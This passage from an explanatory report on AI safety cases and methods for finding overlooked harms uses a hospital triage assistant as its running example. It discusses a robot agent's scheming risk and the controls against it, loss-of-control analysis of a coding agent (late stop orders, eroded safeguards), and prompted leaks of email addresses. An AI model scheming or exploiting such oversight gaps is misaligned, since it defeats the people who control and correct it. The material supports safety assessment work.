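| Abilities needed to cause harm | Exceptional stealth and basic situational awareness | Argue this again, because one fault in the code could be enough | Lower threshold |
| Test results | Low scores on chosen tasks | Keep the scores, but explain what they show about smaller harms | Lower threshold |
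| Oversight | Google's internal arrangements | Describe and test its own | New user |
| Physical protection | None | Show that the robot has limits its software cannot override | New product |

The limits on the robot protect workers whether a fault comes from scheming or from an unintended error, so evidence that the limits work could support more than one claim.

RobotCorp's top-level claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months. Barrett and colleagues divide this allowance by cause:

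1/10,000 = 1/20,000 (human malice) + 1/40,000 (mistakes) + 1/40,000 (scheming)

They develop only the scheming branch and leave malice and mistakes to separate safety cases. They also acknowledge that nobody has justified the 1 in 10,000 figure.

Testing alone could not prove probabilities this small. Even if no test led to harm, RobotCorp would need about 120,000 independent three-month trials to be 95 per cent confident that the chance of harm from scheming was below 1 in 40,000. It has to rely on an argument about its controls instead, and most of the evidence for those controls does not exist yet. Barrett and colleagues therefore changed the decision the case was meant to support. RobotCorp's head of product development would decide whether to pay for the controls and the evidence, rather than whether to use the agent.

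A case with a low threshold also covers larger harms, since every loss of $1 billion is a loss of more than $10 million, but it may not show that they are improbable enough. People usually demand a much lower probability for a worse outcome, as Clymer and colleagues recommend. RobotCorp's claim allows a chance of roughly 4 in 10,000 a year, which is 4,000 times the limit that Buhl and colleagues use in their example of an event with 1,000 deaths, so its case would not show that a catastrophe was improbable enough. DeepMind's case would not protect RobotCorp's workers from small accidents.

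### Four top-level claims for one triage assistant

The same problem arises when the kind of harm changes. The table lists one possible top-level claim for the triage assistant under each harm family. The limits are examples, and a hospital or regulator would have to justify them.

| Family | Top-level claim |
|---|---|
| Physical | In this department, no more than ten urgent patients a year will wait too long because the assistant under-rated them. |
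| Rights | The assistant will not under-rate urgent patients from any ethnic group more than 1.5 times as often as other urgent patients. |
| Societal | Five years after hospitals nationwide adopt the assistant, clinicians' average score when they triage without it will have fallen by less than 5 per cent as a result. |
| Catastrophic | In any year, the assistant will add less than one in 10 million to the chance of an event that kills 1,000 people or more. |

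With the figures used so far, the vendor could probably defend the physical claim. The assistant's errors delay treatment for six patients in an average year, and the number would exceed ten by chance in only about one year in 23. The rights claim is false, because the assistant under-rates one group three times as often as everyone else. A vendor that wrote a safety case only for the physical claim could therefore get the same assistant approved without mentioning the disparity.

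Some of the evidence can support several claims, but most of it cannot.

| Evidence | Physical | Rights | Societal | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the model, its users and its setting | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Error rate on past urgent patients | Yes | Only with enough patients and data on ethnicity | No | No |
| Share of errors that nurses catch | Yes | No | Partly, because a fall could be a sign of lost skill | No |
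| Clinicians' scores without the assistant | Partly, for days when it is out of service | No | Yes | No |
| Tests of help with pathogen design | No | No | No | Yes |
| Proof that staff can switch the assistant off quickly | Yes | Yes | Partly, because skills may take years to return | Partly, because a user may already have the advice |

The error rate is the most useful item to share, but testing the rights claim takes more data than testing the physical one. The ethnic group has only 200 urgent patients a year at this hospital. At an error rate of 3 per cent, the assistant would under-rate six of them, and at one and a half times that rate it would under-rate nine. Chance can easily produce a difference of three. Records from ten similar hospitals would give a much clearer comparison, between 60 and 90 patients. The vendor could collect the data for both claims in one study if it planned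 from the beginning to record ethnicity.

The societal claim is about the future, so nobody can prove it before release. The vendor could instead make a claim about how people will respond to early signs of harm. For example, *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) includes the claim that the developer of a hypothetical AI assistant will correct the deployment within a set time, such as a month, after seeing the risk rise towards the threshold.

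A health service would have to act earlier because it responds more slowly. Suppose clinicians' scores fall by 1 per cent every six months and the health service needs a year to stop the decline. To keep the total fall under 5 per cent, it has to act before the fall reaches 3 per cent. The vendor would then need evidence that somebody will measure the scores and has the authority to limit the assistant's use.

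### One large case or several linked ones

A critic might object that a single case for all four claims would prove none of them well. Reviewers would need to understand emergency medicine, discrimination, clinical training and virology. The harms also have no common unit. Feakins and colleagues point out that existential catastrophe appears to have infinite severity, so even a negligible chance of it would dominate a calculation that multiplied probability by severity. A total for all harms would then contain almost no information about missed diagnoses.

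A long document could also give false reassurance. Buhl and colleagues report that critics fault safety cases in general for this, because adequate ones are very hard to write and review. Practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, but there is little empirical evidence either way.

Removing claims from a safety case makes it more likely that all the remaining claims are true, but it doesn't make the system any safer. If a case depends on 20 independent claims and each has a 95 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is only 36 per cent. With three claims it is 86 per cent. This seems to support the critic, but the people whom the 17 dropped claims concerned face the same risks as before. The objection is a good reason to avoid putting everything into one document, but not to leave the other harms unexamined.

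A better solution is to write several linked cases. Each would make a claim narrow enough for specialists to check, and would list the harms it excludes and which case covers each one. RobotCorp's scheming case partly does this by explicitly assigning malice and mistakes to other cases.

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues go further by making the exclusion itself a claim. In their example, the developer tries to show that an assistant does not increase a certain class of risk above a threshold. One branch of the argument covers a single route, in which the assistant helps inexperienced people misuse it. Another claim is that the assistant cannot create risks of that class in any other way, so the developer has to answer a reviewer who thinks of another route. This requirement covers only risks within the chosen class, so a developer making a case about biological weapons would still not have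 to address unequal treatment.

Linked cases have weaknesses of their own, particularly for harms with more than one cause. RobotCorp assigns each of these harms to the branch for its dominant cause, but Barrett and colleagues had not tested that rule on them. When they compared their work with British guidance on employees who harm their own organisations, they noticed that their own work did not consider an AI system influencing staff or helping an outsider. They had left misuse to another safety case, and they admit that this might have been a mistake in a real project.

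Safeguards can also affect several claims at once. A filter that blocks questions about dangerous viruses would support the triage assistant's claim about catastrophic harm, but it could stop a nurse from getting help with an infectious patient. Specialists who each read only their own case would miss this conflict. Feakins and colleagues make a similar point about separate cases for different stages of development, since decisions at one stage affect the next. Somebody therefore has to read the linked cases together before release.

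The other danger is that nobody writes the cases for malice and mistakes. Those two categories account for three quarters of the total allowance in RobotCorp's calculation, and Barrett and colleagues developed neither case. Even a perfect argument about scheming would leave the top-level claim unproved until both were finished.

For this reason, each exclusion should state whether the other case exists, who is responsible for it and whether its failure would stop the release. A vendor might write that missed diagnoses are outside its catastrophic case, that the hospital's clinical safety team has covered them in a separate case, and that the hospital will not switch the assistant on until both cases pass. For clinicians' loss of skill, it might have to write that nobody has assessed the risk. The hospital could still buy the assistant, but its board would know that the safety case did not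 cover that harm.

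## Ways of finding harms that the chosen list omits

Someone has to think of a harm, such as clinicians' loss of skill, before a vendor can report that nobody has assessed it. Assessors can look for harms missing from their list by comparing it with other lists, analysing how people and machines control one another, having testers or software generate possible harms, or studying incidents. All these methods depend on somebody's earlier idea of what counts as harm, so they can miss the same harms as the list.

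### Comparing one taxonomy with another

The easiest method is to match the categories of one list with those of another. Any category without a match is a possible omission. In *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) did this with 18 frameworks, including laws, technical standards and research catalogues, and found that the frameworks organise risk in four ways. All three researchers work for Eticas, an auditing firm whose own taxonomy has 70 types of risk in ten categories.

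| Organised by | Examples | Where an assessor of the triage assistant might start |
|---|---|---|
| What can go wrong | Eticas, the MIT repository | Wrong ratings, unequal accuracy, leaked records |
| Stage of the system's life | IBM's risk atlas | Training records, then the ratings |
| Source of the risk | China's AI safety governance framework | The model itself, or the way the hospital uses it |
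| Ethical principle | The OECD's AI principles | Fairness, transparency, accountability |

Because of these differences, Eticas could match its taxonomy with the Chinese framework only at the level of whole categories.

If Eticas only searches other taxonomies for matches to its own headings, it won't find harms it has left out. Galdon Clavell and colleagues therefore also started from the 12 risk areas in the generative AI profile from NIST, the US standards agency, and checked whether their taxonomy covered each one. It covered seven directly and four partly, and they recorded intellectual property as a gap. The taxonomy does include leaks of confidential material, but they consider copyright and patents beyond what an audit of a system can measure. Because they recorded a gap instead of claiming a weak match, clients can see that they need to look elsewhere for help with intellectual property.

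Eticas matched its own taxonomy by hand, so an outsider might call some of the four partial matches gaps too. Comparing taxonomies also finds only harms that somebody else has published. For example, Eticas has not yet released its category that includes loss of skill, so a hospital using the public version would not find that harm there.

An assessment can have a heading for a harm and still test for it poorly. In the version Eticas tried out, the entry on leaks of personal information listed three ways a leak could happen. Eticas had tests for two and left a visible empty slot for the third. Even the existing tests gave very different results depending on how strongly the prompt encouraged a leak. An early version of GPT-4 revealed email addresses in none of the trials when the prompt gave no example of a leak, in 51 per cent when it gave one, and in 84 per cent when it gave three.

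### Starting from losses instead of failures

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed with colleagues, looks for danger in the way people and machines control one another. Older methods such as failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) ask how each component could fail, so they can miss accidents in which every component works as designed. For the triage assistant, STPA would have four steps:

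1. Losses. The analyst asks the people involved what they are unwilling to lose, such as patients' lives, equal treatment and the ability to triage without the assistant.
2. Control structure. The analyst draws who controls what, and what information comes back. Nurses normally decide the order of patients, but if managers require them to follow the ratings, the assistant is in effect controlling the nurses.
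3. Unsafe control actions. For each action, the analyst asks what would happen if somebody took it wrongly, failed to take it, took it too early or too late, or continued it for the wrong length of time. A nurse might send a patient to the waiting room before checking their pulse.
4. Loss scenarios. The analyst works out how this could happen. Perhaps nurses never learn what became of the patients they sent away, so they don't notice that the ratings are too low.

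The analysis produces safety requirements, and the analyst can trace each one back to a loss. The diagram can also reveal missing information. For example, if nobody measures how well nurses triage unaided, the diagram will have no arrow carrying that information back to the managers.

*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared STPA with two older methods. Three groups of seven students used each method once, on the software for train doors, anti-lock brakes or an aircraft collision warning system.

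| Method | Share of all safety requirements reported | Share of requirement types covered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |

STPA took 23 per cent longer than FMEA but produced 36 per cent more requirements. The shares in the first column add up to 100 per cent, so they measure how the reported requirements were divided among the methods, not how many real hazards all three missed. The experiment also had only nine group sessions, and none of the systems used AI.

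The evidence on AI comes from case studies. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, applied STPA to a warning system for sepsis in premature babies, an automatic insulin dosing system and image generators that artists use for storyboards. In the sepsis case, they found that a clinician might misread or overtrust an imperfect alert, a danger that an accuracy test of the model could miss. They also found that AI systems need extra attention to changes over time, because retraining or new uses can outpace the safeguards.

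The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show how many of these hazards another method would have found. STPA can also miss harms if its list of losses is incomplete. For the sepsis system, Rismani and colleagues listed death or injury, lost time, damage to the physician's reputation and loss of privacy, but not unequal accuracy or loss of clinical skill. They recommend choosing losses with the help of existing taxonomies, regulations and affected communities, so the assessor still depends on a list. The best argument for their approach is that writing down the losses first gives other people a chance to object.

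More recently, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applied STPA and two related methods to a generic AI company whose staff use an AI agent to write code. In companies' public documents, Carlucci and colleagues found a named role with authority to expand an AI system's use, but none with authority to reduce it. They also described how an order to stop the agent could come too late, and how many small, sensible exceptions could weaken several safeguards at once. Tests of the model alone would not reveal these problems. Because they worked from public information, they could not confirm that these problems exist inside any company, and they expect that other analysts would identify different hazards.

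STPA can take a lot of work. According to *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), it can produce 80 unsafe actions and 320 loss scenarios for a system with only five components and 20 control actions. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) found that standard STPA missed some hazards of a system that learns. An extended version that also covers the development process found more but took longer.

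### Searching without fixed categories

Red teaming, in which testers try to make a system behave badly, can be done without a list of harms. A developer gives testers the system and some time, and they report the conversations that worry them. The testers who were uneasy about the GPT-4o update found a problem this way, but managers overruled their vague warning.

A developer can also lose unusual findings when it turns them into tests. *Constitutional AI* (Anthropic, 2022) describes a multiple-choice test of whether a model could classify the harmful behaviour in red-teaming conversations. The test used only the nine most common labels that crowdworkers had given that behaviour. This was reasonable for the paper's purpose, but a release test built the same way would leave out the rare harms that open-ended testing is meant to find.

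Outsiders have little evidence about how much open-ended red teaming adds, partly because companies keep the work secret. A developer could measure this itself by giving one team a list and another team none. The overlap between their findings would also give a rough estimate of what both teams missed, by a method that ecologists use to count animals:

estimated total = (harms found by team A × harms found by team B) / harms found by both

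If two teams search for harms separately and find 30 and 20, with 12 in common, the estimated total is 30 × 20 / 12, or 50. Together they have found 38, so about 12 are still undiscovered. This estimate assumes that the teams work independently and that all harms are equally easy to find. If the teams have the same blind spots, their lists will overlap more than independent lists would, which makes the estimate too low.

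People affected by a system can also help identify harms. For the storyboard case, Rismani and colleagues interviewed eight people and held a workshop for 15, including artists, and the losses they identified included creativity and diversity. For the sepsis system, they relied mainly on a published paper and a meeting with its developers, and their list of losses was shorter. Nurses or parents might plausibly have added to it, but the two systems raise such different concerns that the comparison is only weak evidence that involving affected people reveals more harms.

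*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) reports the conclusions of a meeting of more than 45 AI experts and practitioners, who recommended that affected communities have a larger role and that taxonomies cover more harms. The paper does not test whether wider participation finds more harms.

### Software that suggests harms

Several tools use language models to help developers imagine harms. One of the best studied, *AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023), makes a grid of the people a system affects and the ways the system could go wrong. For each cell, it writes the start of a short story, such as one about a job applicant whom the system wrongly rejects, and crowdworkers and a language model complete the story.

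In one trial, 98 crowdworkers and GPT-3 gave 4,113 answers about the harms that five imaginary systems might cause, and all but 7 per cent of the answers were meaningful. For a system that diagnoses disease, the crowdworkers named an average of 8.2 kinds of harm for each affected group, GPT-3 named 7.7, and together they named 11.0. Part of this increase probably came from having twice as many answers. A fairer test would compare the combined answers with an equally large set from crowdworkers alone.

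Mentioning financial strain in an AHA! story led people and GPT-3 to give more examples of lost jobs, loans and opportunities. Such a detail is useful if an assessor already suspects harms of that kind, but it may draw attention away from others, as the shortened fault trees did. Buçinca and colleagues also compared single errors with repeated ones and found no significant difference in the types of harm. The wording may have been too subtle, since one version mentioned "a post" and the other "posts". Until someone tests a clearer version, we have little reason to expect AHA! to find harms that build up slowly.

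Nine professionals who reviewed the results from AHA! found harms they thought they would otherwise have missed. They disagreed about whether to use it at the start or as a later check, and some noted that it replaces imagining harms with reviewing them.

Farsight offers similar help while a developer writes instructions for a language model. It shows related news of AI incidents and suggests uses, affected people and harms that the developer can edit. In its evaluation, *Farsight* (2024) collected 895 distinct harms from 42 participants, about 21 each. That number alone doesn't show how many the participants would have missed without help. Another tool, RiskRAG, generates possible risks from information about a model. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) reviewed eight such tools, including these three, and found that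 all were designed for individuals rather than team discussion.

Govers and colleagues tested AI help in listing risks in ten workshops with 54 people. For a companion chatbot, teams with AI help listed 96 risks and teams without it listed 80. For a system that helps allocate kidneys, the totals were 46 and 42. The differences are modest and there were few teams, so one talkative team could account for much of them. The risks that people thought of were more often systemic or long-term, while the AI's suggestions mostly concerned what the model could or couldn't do. This suggests that AI help is least useful for the harms that developers' lists already tend to omit.

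The teams assessing the companion chatbot with AI help also became more confident in their ability to assess risk and more willing to recommend the chatbot. Their confidence may have been justified, because they had found more ways to reduce the risks. But if a tool repeats the gaps in a familiar taxonomy, greater confidence would make the problem worse. The first version of this tool used a six-category taxonomy from DeepMind to suggest what the team had not yet covered.

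### Revising the list after incidents

Incidents can reveal harms that nobody imagined. An organisation could require itself to revise its list whenever an incident fits no category. Slattery and colleagues did something similar with published risks when they expanded their taxonomy to include those that didn't fit.

The rule works only if the people who sort incidents can say that one does not fit, which can be difficult. Suppose the triage assistant goes offline for a day and nurses take twice as long to triage patients as they did before the hospital bought it. A clerk could file this under "computer failure", and nobody would investigate the nurses' loss of skill. The hospital can reduce this problem by recording cause and harm separately. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) uses a codebook that gives every AI malfunction the same risk type whatever its consequences, but labels the type of harm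 separately.

*RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) comes closest to testing this kind of revision. It describes a system that recommends past incidents relevant to a new AI product. The researchers started with eight features for comparing products and incidents, such as technology and type of user. They then watched 21 people use the system and added 13 features based on their comments, including categories of harm and vulnerable groups. A language model used as a judge rated the system's recommendations above those of a generic system in 86.2 per cent of comparisons before the revision and 91.4 per cent after it.

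The higher score is weak evidence that the revised system finds more harms. Tang and colleagues drew both the new features and the judge's new criteria from the same users' comments, which gave the revised system an advantage. The revision also responded to users rather than to incidents that didn't fit the original features. RiskLens adds new incidents every month, but a language model must choose exactly one permitted value for each original feature. The model could therefore give a new kind of incident an old label without alerting anyone.

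Incident collections also omit some harms. *RealHarm* (2025) gathers 68 real failures of chatbots and similar applications, but includes only those that could harm the organisation using the AI system. A hospital that used this collection to revise its list might learn much about reputational damage but little about harms to patients.

Even a good rule takes effect only after something has gone wrong, and it does nothing about harms that never produce an incident. A hospital can partly solve the second problem by treating a bad measurement as an incident. For example, if clinicians' unaided scores fall by 3 per cent, someone should have to investigate, as they would after a missed diagnosis.

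### The cost of a longer list

Every method described so far tends to lengthen the list, which can make an assessment worse. Suppose a hospital can run 3,000 test cases, each case can test for only one harm, and a fault shows up in 1 per cent of the relevant cases. With ten harms on the list, each gets 300 cases, and the hospital has a 95 per cent chance of seeing a given fault at least once. With 60 harms, each gets 50 cases, and the chance falls to about 40 per cent.

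Whether the longer list finds more faults depends on how many of the added harms are real. If the assistant has five of the first ten faults and two of the other 50, the short list would reveal an average of 4.8 faults and the long list only 2.8. The hospital would do better to keep all 60 harms on the list, rule most of them out with a few quick questions, and use its test cases on the rest. Eticas works roughly this way, since a full audit usually covers ten to thirty of its 70 types of risk. The assessor should record why it left out each of the others, as companies were also expected to do in the study that scored their safety frameworks.

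More tests also produce more false alarms, so assessors should usually measure a newly discovered harm before treating it as a reason to block a release.

Finer categories can also reduce agreement. Two people may agree that an incident involves discrimination but disagree about whether to classify it as stereotyping or as worse service. A taxonomy with several levels helps, because assessors can report the broad category when they cannot agree on the narrow one. It doesn't help with disagreements about severity or likelihood. In the Farsight study, three raters scored the likelihood that an email tool would leak other users' data at 3, 1 and 2 on a four-point scale.

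### One standard or several

Galdon Clavell and colleagues argue that different taxonomies should coexist because they serve different purposes. Researchers need a long catalogue, engineers need to know the stage at which a problem arises, policymakers need shared principles, and auditors need risks they can test. A single standard would also be slow to change. Galdon Clavell and colleagues estimate that AI agents came into use in about 18 months, while laws and standards take years, and they found that every binding framework they examined predated the adoption of agents.

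Using several lists also gives some protection against a shared mistake, because a harm missing from one may appear in another. The protection is limited because list writers borrow from one another, and it depends on a hospital that finds a problem telling the others.

The case for one standard is strongest when somebody has to compare results. Galdon Clavell and colleagues acknowledge that regulators cannot easily compare audits based on different taxonomies, and that clients cannot tell how much an audit covers. A vendor could also choose the list on which its product looks best. François and colleagues add that a lack of common standards for safety tools makes them slower and more expensive to use.

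Eticas publishes much of its taxonomy for anyone to use but keeps most of its testing methods private, so it would benefit commercially if other organisations adopted its categories. Its proposal still has merit, because shared category names would let auditors compare findings from different tests.

Combining a common minimum for reporting with freedom to search more widely would keep most of the advantages of both approaches. A regulator could require every hospital to report missed diagnoses and unequal accuracy in the same way, so no vendor could avoid those questions by choosing another list. Each hospital would also have to look for the harms listed in at least one taxonomy from a different harm family and publish any it found outside the common minimum. The regulator could then add those harms to the minimum if other hospitals were likely to face them.
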